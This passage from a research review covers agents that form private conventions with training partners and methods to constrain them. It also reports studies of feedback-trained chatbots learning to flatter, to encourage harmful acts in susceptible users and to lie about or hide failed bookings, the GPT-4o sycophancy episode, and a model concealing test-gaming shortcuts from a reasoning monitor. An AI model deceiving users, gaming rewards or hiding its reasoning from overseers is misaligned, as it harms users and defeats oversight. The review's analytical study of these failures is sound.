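The two sides are equal only if $\pi$ is a best response to every partner in the pool. By the second assumption, some policy achieves this, so the best policy for the pool must too. The learner therefore forms a joint solution with partners that use no signalling convention. By definition, a policy from a signalling convention fits only its own counterpart, so the learner has no such convention either. The same argument applies at the next level.

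The premises already contain most of the conclusion. The designers supply clean partners at the bottom and assume that one policy can suit them all perfectly. By definition, a signalling convention must be exclusive to one partner, so a policy that suits several does not qualify. The proof never uses the condition that the protocol is arbitrary.

The second assumption also excludes the cases where private codes are most troublesome. If two level-0 people in the drinks game use different codes, an assistant that sees the first button cannot know whose code applies, so it cannot do as well as one made for the person it is helping. No policy meets the assumption in this case, so the theorem does not apply. The assumption is more reasonable in the salad kitchen, because a cook can watch its partner for a few steps and still deliver on time. The level-0 programs are also easy to write there, but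 it is hard to imagine a complete set of hand-written partners for a task like helping someone draft a contract.

### Strangers from other runs, and 25 people

Biswas and colleagues tested nine pairs of jointly trained agents in this kitchen. Success fell from 100 per cent with their original partners to 18.75 per cent with partners from one another's runs. For agents trained in levels, the fall from familiar to new partners was between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points.

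The contrast is large, but recipe choice could account for most of it. With nine runs and three recipes, at least a quarter of the pairings between cooks from different runs must involve two that make the same recipe. If all of those pairs succeeded and all others failed, the success rate would be 25 per cent or a little higher. The measured rate is lower, so some pairs with the same recipe must have failed. Biswas and colleagues confirm this and take it as a sign of signalling conventions. The failures could also come from differences in timing or in where a cook waits, which an onlooker could see and describe.

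The two groups of agents also played with different kinds of unfamiliar partners. The agents trained in levels played with level-1 partners, which had learned to wait and follow. The jointly trained agents played with one another, and none of them had practised following an unfamiliar partner's lead. One flexible partner can be enough to win a game that two rigid partners would lose, so part of the difference may come from the choice of partners.

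Such figures seem to depend a lot on the details. In an earlier, shorter paper, Biswas and colleagues report 90 per cent success with eight new partners, compared with 57.5 per cent for the next best method. One of the comparison methods failed every game in that paper but won half its games in the later one.

The later paper also reports a test with 25 people, six of whom had never played Overcooked. Each played ten games with NestRL and ten with PACE, a method that tries to identify its partner but had trained only with level-0 programs. Teams with NestRL delivered the salad in 79.6 per cent of games, compared with 52 per cent for teams with PACE (p = 0.024). NestRL's results improved over the five games of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated NestRL 4.4 and PACE 2.6 for how well the agent adapted to them.

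This is good evidence that practice with adaptive partners helps an agent work with people. It is less relevant to co-training, because nobody in the study played with a jointly trained agent. Participants also didn't play with a version of PACE trained in levels, which had done as well as NestRL in simulation, or with the language model, which had done better in this kitchen.

The level-1 partners also adapt more narrowly than people do. They learned to choose among three recipes written by the designers, and their memory lasts five games. A person who plays longer might start leaving a tomato on the counter to mean "your turn to choose". No level-1 partner did this on purpose, so the agent has not practiced learning what such a signal means.

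## Can joint training be constrained so that people can follow the result?

NestRL avoids private codes by never letting two learners change at once. Other methods let both partners keep learning but either remove the reward for arbitrary codes or limit what one partner may infer from the other's actions.

### Shuffling the labels

The Hanabi bot that trained with randomly relabelled colours, and did much better with people than a self-play bot, came from a method that Hu and colleagues call Other-Play. The designer lists every relabelling $\varphi$ that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two colours. Training then looks for the policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ that maximise

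$$\mathbb{E}_{\varphi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \varphi(\pi^2))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings, all equally likely. Self-play would maximise $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ instead. In practice, each player gets its own randomly relabelled version of the game, so one player's red may be the other's blue.

In the drinks game, a perfect code averages only 1/3 over the six ways to relabel the symbols, the same as with partners from other runs. An assistant that always fetches tea also averages 1/3, so training no longer favours a code.

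Suppose the person can also open a hatch that shows the assistant the right drink, but doing so reduces the reward by 0.2. Ordinary joint training leads to the code, which earns 1, over the hatch, which earns 0.8. Other-Play leads to the hatch, because under it the code earns only 1/3. Ben would also know how to use a hatch without a card. If the labels stayed the same for a long session, partners with memory could still gain under Other-Play by working out a code during that session, but they couldn't rely on one from before they met.

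In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of the basic self-play agents from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents that also predicted whether their cards were playable, it rose from 17.65 to 22.07. In the test with 20 people, the Other-Play bot's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on 3 (p = 0.004).

The method works only on symmetries that the designer can name. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, but it would be hard to list every interchangeable detail of a household task. Shuffling the labels also doesn't remove a code in which every label means the same thing. One Other-Play agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card.

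### Taking a partner's actions literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, limit how an agent interprets its partner. The agent treats everything its partner has done so far as if it came from a fixed, known policy $\pi_0$, but expects both players to follow the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, from now on. In simplified notation, the value of action $a$ after observations $h$ is

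$$Q(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(h)}\left[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(s')\right].$$

Here $B_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each hidden state $s$ if the past actions came from $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(s')$ is the reward expected from the next state $s'$ onwards. Usually $\pi_0$ acts at random, so its choice of hint reveals nothing about its intentions, and the agent can use only the hint's literal content.

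A small game shows the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, who can't see it, tries to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code. Some pairs use it to mean "dog" and others "cat", so partners from different runs get +10 about half the time and −10 the other half. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it at random, so he would take the 0.5 points if she relied on it. Alice expects this, so she removes the barrier instead and the pair earns 5. Partners from ten separate runs all did the same. In the drinks game, the method would likewise make the buttons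 useless and the hatch worth using.

Designers can bring conventions back gradually by training agents in levels. A level-2 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from the level-1 policy, a level-3 agent uses the level-2 policy, and so on. If a level-1 player would normally share useful facts, a level-2 agent can infer something when its partner doesn't give a hint. NestRL also has levels, but its learner plays with frozen partners from the level below. In off-belief learning, both players use the new policy, and only the policy they use to interpret past actions is fixed.

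The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi. The clone is a model that imitates human players from an online platform. The self-play agents used different neural networks from the rest, so their row is only roughly comparable.

| Training method | With own partner | With partners from other runs | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
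| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scored almost 21 points without any conventions. In more than 60 per cent of its plays, the agent already knew both the colour and the rank of the card. The higher levels recovered the remaining points and still worked with partners from other runs. Their conventions are easier to explain than those of self-play because each level responds to the behaviour of the one below. An observer who understands level 1 can therefore work out the higher levels in turn.

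Other-Play's low score with the clone suggests that its agents share habits that people don't have. The off-belief paper reports that Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to signal playable cards. Other-Play is the best choice for an agent whose partner also uses it, but human players have no reason to think that way.

Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning leads to a single policy once $\pi_0$ and the amount of randomness in the policy's choices are fixed. The proof requires players to take turns. If two players have to choose the same side of a corridor at the same moment, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method is no better than self-play. In practice, the higher levels in the pet game began to differ between runs because small errors grew from one level to the next. The agents also don't adapt to a partner or create new conventions during a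 game, as people often do.

### When the score and the players disagree

A good score doesn't guarantee that people can follow what their partner is doing. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people each play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The order varied, and participants did not know which agent they were playing with.

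Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.709). But participants preferred SmartBot on seven of the eight questions that compared the two directly, including which agent they trusted more, which they understood more and which understood them better. They had no clear preference on the eighth question, about mental workload. Some participants found Other-Play little effort because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

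Even the three participants who reached 24 points with Other-Play in at least one game gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play lower than the 10 less experienced ones did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players probably had firmer expectations of what a hint should mean, so they noticed more often when Other-Play didn't meet them.

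This is the closest test so far of whether people can follow a strategy from constrained joint training, and the result is discouraging for Other-Play. It doesn't show that the constraint failed, because participants did not play with an ordinary self-play agent for comparison. They also rated their own understanding and did not have to predict the agent's next move.

In a later study with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, off-belief agents were among the best rated and Other-Play again received low ratings. Scores only weakly predicted which agents people preferred. But the study describes the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play as comparable, so the strong preference for SmartBot in the smaller study may depend on who took part. The good ratings for off-belief agents matter more here, because the original paper had tested them only with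 the clone.

### Making unusual behaviour expensive

Neither Other-Play nor off-belief learning needs recordings of people. Human-regularised training uses such recordings to keep joint learning close to human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give each player $i$ the objective

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

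The first term is the reward the player expects when it follows $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. The policy $\tau_i$ is a clone of human play. The KL divergence measures how far the player's choices are from the clone's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the two policies match and large when the player often does things that people rarely do. If the weight $\lambda$ is zero, the penalty disappears and the players can settle on any code that earns reward. If $\lambda$ is very large, they copy the clone, including its mistakes. At values in between, they depart from human habits only where the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

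Suppose the buttons in the drinks game show a teacup, a coffee bean and an orange, and people press the matching picture 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. Two programs train together, and one of them presses the buttons. If that program always presses the matching picture, its penalty is $\lambda \ln(1/0.9)$, or about $0.11\lambda$. If it uses a code that gives every drink the wrong picture, the penalty is $\lambda \ln(1/0.05)$, or about $3\lambda$. Both codes earn a reward of 1, so any positive weight $\lambda$ favours the matching code. But if the buttons show neutral symbols that people press at random, every perfect code has a penalty of $\lambda \ln 3$ and the six-way tie remains, because the penalty can only separate equally rewarded codes when people already favour some buttons over others.

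### Diplomacy and Hanabi

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one player can win, but players almost always need allies to win. Bakhtin and colleagues studied the version without messages, where players signal their intentions only through their moves.

Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with the penalty. The penalty's weight varied between simulated players, so some stayed close to human play while others pursued reward more freely. In real games, Diplodocus used a low weight for its own moves but still predicted human-like moves from the others. It could therefore play better than the people it learned from without predicting that everyone else would play the same way.

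The researchers tested it among a varied group of programs and in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The table gives average scores. If all seven players scored equally, each would get about 14 per cent. The two versions of Diplodocus used different ranges of weights in training.

| Agent | Score with other programs | Score with people |
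|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Best response to a frozen clone | 18% | 23% |
| Self-play that started from a clone | 15% | |
| Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

Starting from human data did little by itself. Both self-play agents without the penalty moved away from human play during training, including the one that had started from a clone. To limit this drift, one variant kept its newly trained policy out of the self-play games, and its score with other programs rose to 20 per cent. Diplodocus-High, which was trained with the penalty, did better still and remained good at predicting human moves throughout training.

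The usual alternative to co-training is to train a best response to a frozen clone, and constrained joint training clearly beat it in the games with other programs. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the frozen clone blunders more than people do, and that an agent trained against it overfits to those blunders. In the games with people, the lead was only three or four percentage points, and each score had a standard error of four, so the tournament does not settle which approach is better. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which each picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. But Diplomacy is partly competitive, so some of the agent's success may come from competing well against people rather than cooperating with them.

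Hanabi gives a purely cooperative test. Dizdarević and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in self-play to make their Hanabi proxies, which lost much of their resemblance to human play without it. The more human-like agent of Hu, Wu and colleagues, whose lead over a plain best response was not statistically significant, also trained with a penalty. But its partner was a frozen human model, so the experiment tests the penalty and not joint learning. When the agent estimated future rewards, it assumed that its next move would be the one that maximised

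$$Q(h,a) + \lambda \log \tau(a \mid h),$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$. At this weight, a move that people choose 1 per cent of the time has to be worth about 0.4 points more than one they choose half the time. The penalty therefore decides between moves of similar value but rarely blocks a much better one.

The researchers also used the penalty to build the human model. They added search to their clone of human players and kept the search close to the clone with four penalty weights, each representing a different level of skill. Playing with itself, the model averaged 21.81 points under the strongest penalty and 22.66 under the weakest, about two to three points more than the plain clone. The method needs a lot of computing power, since the search alone took 500 graphics processors 42 hours, and a new task for an assistant would rarely come with as many recordings as Hanabi.

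### Would the agents keep speaking English?

Language is a much larger set of conventions than the rules for hinting in Hanabi. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that agents trained by self-play from scratch, with a free channel for messages, would almost certainly not end up using English. English is as arbitrary to such agents as any of the six codes for drinks.

Agents that negotiate in English from the start are easier for people to follow, but joint training could still pull them away from ordinary English. If the reward depends only on the deal they reach, they lose no reward by dropping grammar or giving a word a new meaning. The Diplomacy agents' moves drifted away from human play in a similar way, even though one of the agents had started from human data. That is only indirect evidence about language, because those agents exchanged no messages.

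A penalty for departing from a model of human writing would discourage strange sentences, but the agents could still use ordinary sentences as a code. Suppose a negotiator can open with either of two polite greetings that people use equally often. If it uses one when it will accept a low price and the other when it won't, a reader sees only normal English, and across many conversations the two greetings appear as often as they would between people. The penalty would catch this code only if the model of human writing also took account of the negotiator's private price limit. Fluent English is therefore weak evidence that a conversation means what it appears to mean.

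### An assistant that expects to be taught

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses calculation instead of training to determine how a person and a robot should act if each reasons about the other, starting from what the person would do alone.

In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks, and only the person knows which shape to build. Two blocks are already stacked, and each partner places one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

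A simple robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. Someone who wants the first shape would always place a block at the side, while someone who wants the second would do so half the time. If the robot starts with a belief of $b$ in the first shape and sees a block at the side, its belief becomes

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 0.2$, this is only 1/3, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the second shape. A person who wants the first shape cannot prevent this, because placing a block on top would make the robot even more certain of the second.

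The improved robot assumes that the person knows how the simple robot thinks and chooses a block to teach it. A person who wants the second shape would then put the block on top, because this makes the simple robot certain. The improved robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape. The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start, which is what "corrigible" means in the paper. Teaching takes no extra step, because the shape needs the signaling block anyway.

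The result depends heavily on the theory's assumption that the person is almost perfectly rational, anticipates the simple robot's response and acts on even a tiny advantage. If the simple robot rarely makes mistakes and initially assigns the first shape a probability below 1/3, the advantage of signalling with the side block is extremely small. The paper checks its results with calculations for the two shapes and reports no tests with people.

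Someone who isn't trying to teach could be worse off with the improved robot. Suppose people want the first shape 20 per cent of the time, both robots know this, and people who want the second shape place their block at the side or on top at random. The simple robot completes the right shape 80 per cent of the time. The improved robot always gets the first shape right but misreads half of the people who want the second, so it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. If everyone taught as the theory assumes, it would succeed every time. People might learn to do this after a few mistakes, but only an experiment could show how quickly.

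The signal is easy to explain because it is based on what each block contributes to the shape. In the drinks game, the buttons have no use of their own. A person acting alone would have no reason to prefer one, so this method would not produce a code.

### Constraining a pair that includes a person

These methods show that partners can learn together without becoming dependent on each other, which weakens the general case against co-training but not the case against co-training without constraints. Each successful constraint adds something that reward alone doesn't provide: a list of interchangeable labels, a fixed way to interpret the past, or a record of how people behave. A designer who has none of these still has good reason to freeze one partner while the other trains.

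Live co-training is harder to constrain because the designer controls only the assistant. None of these experiments included a person who was learning during training. Shuffling the symbols on Ana's buttons every day would prevent a lasting code, but she would have to relearn them each time. An assistant that treated her presses as random would never adopt a code, however clearly she tried to teach it one. Higher levels of off-belief learning could make more use of her signals, but only in ways that follow from the levels below.

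The penalty for unusual behaviour is the easiest to adapt, since it can apply to the assistant alone. The assistant could learn Ana's preferences but be penalised for any response that other people would find strange. This would work best for actions with a familiar meaning, such as handing over a tool or stepping aside. It would do little to stop Ana and the assistant from coming to treat a pause as a request for coffee, if fetching coffee at that moment looks normal to everyone else.

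## Do chatbots trained on their users run the same risk?

Retraining a chatbot on its users' reactions is close to live co-training, because the model changes to suit the users while the users learn which requests work and how to word them. Users usually give this feedback by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that this training attracts companies because the feedback is free, satisfied users come back, and the model can adjust to each person's tastes. They also cite reports from 2023 and 2024 of companies that repeatedly released a chatbot, collected reactions and retrained it.

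A private code is less likely with a chatbot than in the drinks game. A chatbot is trained on a huge amount of human writing before it has any users, so it already uses "tea" to mean tea. In terms of Barrett's urns, nearly all the starting balls favour one code. The chatbot also serves many people with the same weights. Suppose 999 of its 1,000 users mean tea when they ask for "the usual", and only Ana means coffee. If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, bringing tea is right for 999 of them and bringing coffee is right only for Ana, so training pushes it towards the meaning most people share.

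That second protection disappears once the chatbot can recognise Ana. If it keeps notes about her or sees her earlier messages, it can bring her coffee and everyone else tea without losing anything. A supervisor could look up this shorthand in the notes, but would struggle to find it if training had stored it in the model's weights. All this is an inference from the games, since Williams and colleagues looked for harmful behaviour, not private codes.

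Flattery is a better-documented fault in these chatbots than private codes. Unlike a code, which both partners must know, flattery uses words anyone can understand and only requires a user who likes it. It arises because the chatbot is rewarded for the user's approval, which can differ from the user's interest, so the two no longer share a payoff. The machine that steered people in Chasnov and colleagues' game also had a different goal from the people it steered.

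### What wins a thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and a language model estimated how each user would rate the conversation. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely before the next round. They chose four situations in which a harmful reply could earn a good rating.

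| Situation | What pleases the simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Hearing nothing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
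| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. Problems also increased significantly in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Not every user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues then divided the users in the first situation into two groups. Most rated sound advice highly, while a minority rated encouragement highly. The groups also had different background descriptions, which the chatbot could read. Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and give the rest appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

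The arithmetic is the same as for Ana's "usual". Encouraging everyone would please 2 users in 100, and encouraging nobody would please the other 98. Only a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would please all 100.

This behaviour depends on the partner, but it isn't an opaque convention. The susceptible users have not learned a code, and anyone who read their conversations would see the problem. Those conversations are hard to find, though, because 49 out of 50 users get normal advice.

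The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). With a 2 per cent minority, their scores no longer differed from the original's. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could falsely reassure a developer.

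Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot learned a subtler form of deception that got past the filter and still earned good ratings. Instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, it discouraged people from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

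The simulated users in these experiments followed a fixed model of how people give ratings, and the chatbot trained on them still became manipulative. So freezing the partner, the usual protection against private codes, does not prevent flattery or deception when the reward is the partner's approval.

The experiments show what training can produce when feedback has a particular flaw, but are less informative about how often real users' feedback has it. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and they acknowledge that the advice task is unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether the problem grows. They did not use real users, partly because repeatedly deploying such chatbots would raise ethical problems. But they cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training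 on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

Paid evaluators make mistakes too. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human ratings. But a chatbot usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk to a chatbot, so it can treat each one differently.

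### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's first account of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

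In a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the remaining $1-w$, the two rewards are

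$$R_{\text{honest}} = 8 - 3w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 6 + 3w.$$

Once $w$ rises above one third, the flattering reply earns a higher reward than the honest one, even though the main signal and the users' tastes have not changed.

The checks before release missed the problem. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials are judged partly by thumbs-up clicks, so they can favour the same replies that the new reward signal favoured in training. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called that the wrong decision.

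The case is strong evidence that users' approval is a poor test for flattery. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up clicks caused the problem, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also said that the chatbot's memory of past conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Memory would also make it possible for a chatbot to develop a private shorthand with one user, but OpenAI reported no such shorthand, and the faults it did describe were easy to see in the replies.

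OpenAI considers user feedback often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The main difficulty is that people react to a single reply, while some effects take longer to appear. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users looked good. None of these measures requires OpenAI to stop training on users' reactions.

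### Practising with a simulated user

A chatbot can also practise on a proxy human called a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. This makes some kinds of training much cheaper. To judge a reply by where it leads, a developer needs to see several ways the conversation could continue from the same point. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) notes that collecting these from real people during training would be costly and impractical.

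Their method tries to correct a common weakness of chatbots. Training usually rewards the next reply by itself, so a chatbot asked for an article about optimism will write a draft at once instead of asking what tone the user wants. The question earns little at that moment but may save several rounds of revision. Wu and colleagues therefore give reply $m_j$ the reward

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(t_{1:j}, t^f \mid g)\right],$$

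where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including that reply, $t^f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The score $R^*$ adds up success at the task and a language model's rating of the interaction, then subtracts a penalty for length. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It knew the goal and had instructions to copy the style of the user's earlier messages.

Penalizing length would be risky if both sides were learning, because a pair could lose fewer points by inventing a shorthand. Here the simulated user stayed fixed, so the chatbot could benefit only from wording that GPT-4o-mini already understood.

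Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in four ways and compared it with the same model instructed to ask more questions. With the best overall method, accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 12.5 to 16.5 per cent, and the share of code that passed its tests rose from 11 to 13 per cent. The interactivity rating for document editing rose from 62 to 92 out of 100, which is the least surprising gain because training rewarded a very similar rating.

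The test with people is more informative. When 201 online workers wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent.

### Simulated users who are too easy to please

The quality of the simulator seems to matter a great deal. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one small chatbot, changing only the simulated user. Some simulators were language models told to act like users. Another was trained on messages real people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

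In a study with 283 people, the chatbot trained with a role-playing model did no better than the untrained one, winning 50.6 per cent of comparisons (±4.2 points). The chatbot trained with the learned simulator won 58.1 per cent against the untrained one and 57.3 per cent against the one trained with role-play (both ±3.8 points). The role-play-trained chatbot had earned higher rewards with its simulator during training, but the improvement did not carry over to people. Agents in Overcooked and Hanabi also scored well with their training partners and badly with others.

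Suh and colleagues blame the models that play the user in training, which write clear, cooperative messages and respond predictably. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. A chatbot trained only on tidy messages gets little experience of muddled ones, so it overfits to one partner.

More realistic role-play helped, but not enough. In the WildBench test, a chatbot writes the final reply in a real conversation, and language models check it against a list of requirements. The table shows how often each trained chatbot beat the untrained one on this test, along with the simulator's size in parameters.

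| Simulated user | Size | Wins against the untrained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play from the first message | 14 billion | 55% |
| A real first message, then role-play | 14 billion | 60% |
| Role-play with an assigned personality | 14 billion | 61% |
| Role-play with an assigned personality, newer model | 32 billion | 63% |
| Learned from real users | 7 billion | 68% |
| Learned from real users | 14 billion | 68% |
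| Learned from real users | 32 billion | 75% |

Training with even the smallest learned simulator improved the chatbot more than training with a role-playing model over four times its size. The advantage was largest in open-ended work. In creative writing, the chatbot trained with the 14-billion-parameter learned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-play. The difference was not significant in maths and coding, probably because those tasks depend more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

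Suh and colleagues also tested each chatbot with simulators it had not trained with, as in cross-play. Chatbots trained with role-playing models did much worse with the learned simulator, but the chatbot trained with the learned simulator also worked well with role-playing models. The results with people followed the same pattern, so testing a chatbot with several simulators might reveal overfitting before it reaches users.

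In *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues also used a model to play the user, yet their chatbot did help people. The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues tested people on writing documents, which was also one of their training tasks, and directly rewarded task success and brevity. Suh and colleagues trained a smaller model on open-ended conversations of all kinds, with ratings from language models as the only reward. A model playing the user may be good enough to teach a chatbot to ask a useful question about a document, but too orderly to train it for general conversation.

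Users change their habits as chatbots change, and a learned simulator cannot follow them once its training ends. This one learned from conversations that people had with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Suh and colleagues trained a second simulator on later conversations with other chatbots, but used it only for testing.

### A user who does not give the marks

In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the simulated user both talked with the chatbot and supplied its reward. A more realistic simulator could make that setup riskier, because the chatbot would learn flattery that works better on real people. Suh and colleagues used their simulated user only for conversation and had two other language models do the scoring.

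Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained the Minecraft assistant, propose a similar arrangement for language models. They treat a conversation as an assistance game in which each message is an action. A language model would play the user by following instructions, possibly after further training on real conversations. The designer would draw a task from a large collection of written descriptions and show it to the simulated user but not to the assistant. The two would exchange messages until the simulated user ended the conversation, and a separate model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

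The assistant isn't given the task at the start, and its reward depends on the whole conversation, so training encourages it to ask questions. It also has less incentive to deceive, because the judge is given the task and will give unfinished work a low mark even if the assistant persuades the simulated user that the work is finished. In programming, the goal could be a set of tests hidden from the user. The assistant would then be rewarded for finding bugs that the user had missed.

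Suh and colleagues came close to testing this idea. In their experiment, the simulated user knew the goal, the chatbot did not, and the judges saw both the goal and the conversation. The result with real people suggests such training can work if the simulator has learned from real users. But Suh and colleagues measured which replies people preferred and how many requirements a reply met, so their results don't show whether the chatbot became more honest.

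In the case of the broken booking tool, a judge that read only the conversation could believe the chatbot's claim that the booking had succeeded, just as the user did. It would need to see the error message to know that the claim was false. But if it scored only whether the trip was booked, an honest report and a lie would both get zero, because the tool never works. The judge would also have to give credit for telling the user about the error.

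Having a separate judge score the chatbot removes the reward for fooling the user, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit the judge's biases for reward. For this reason, Suh and colleagues used different language models as judges in training and on WildBench.

### Hiding from a grader

Google reported an example of this in October 2026. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for misbehaviour, such as shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might change a program so that it passes a test without working properly. Google measured how a model changes when training puts direct pressure on this written reasoning.

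Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

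If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 it took at the start, it took 126 by the end. Of those, the number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of shortcuts and might have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a similar run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although there was only one small run of each kind.

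In this case the pressure came from a grader, not a partner. The model learned to mention its shortcuts less, and the unmentioned ones conveyed nothing to anyone, unlike a private code, which conveys something to whoever shares it. Hiding the reasoning from the grader helps, but varying or freezing the model's partners would have no effect here. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's stated policy is to avoid training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

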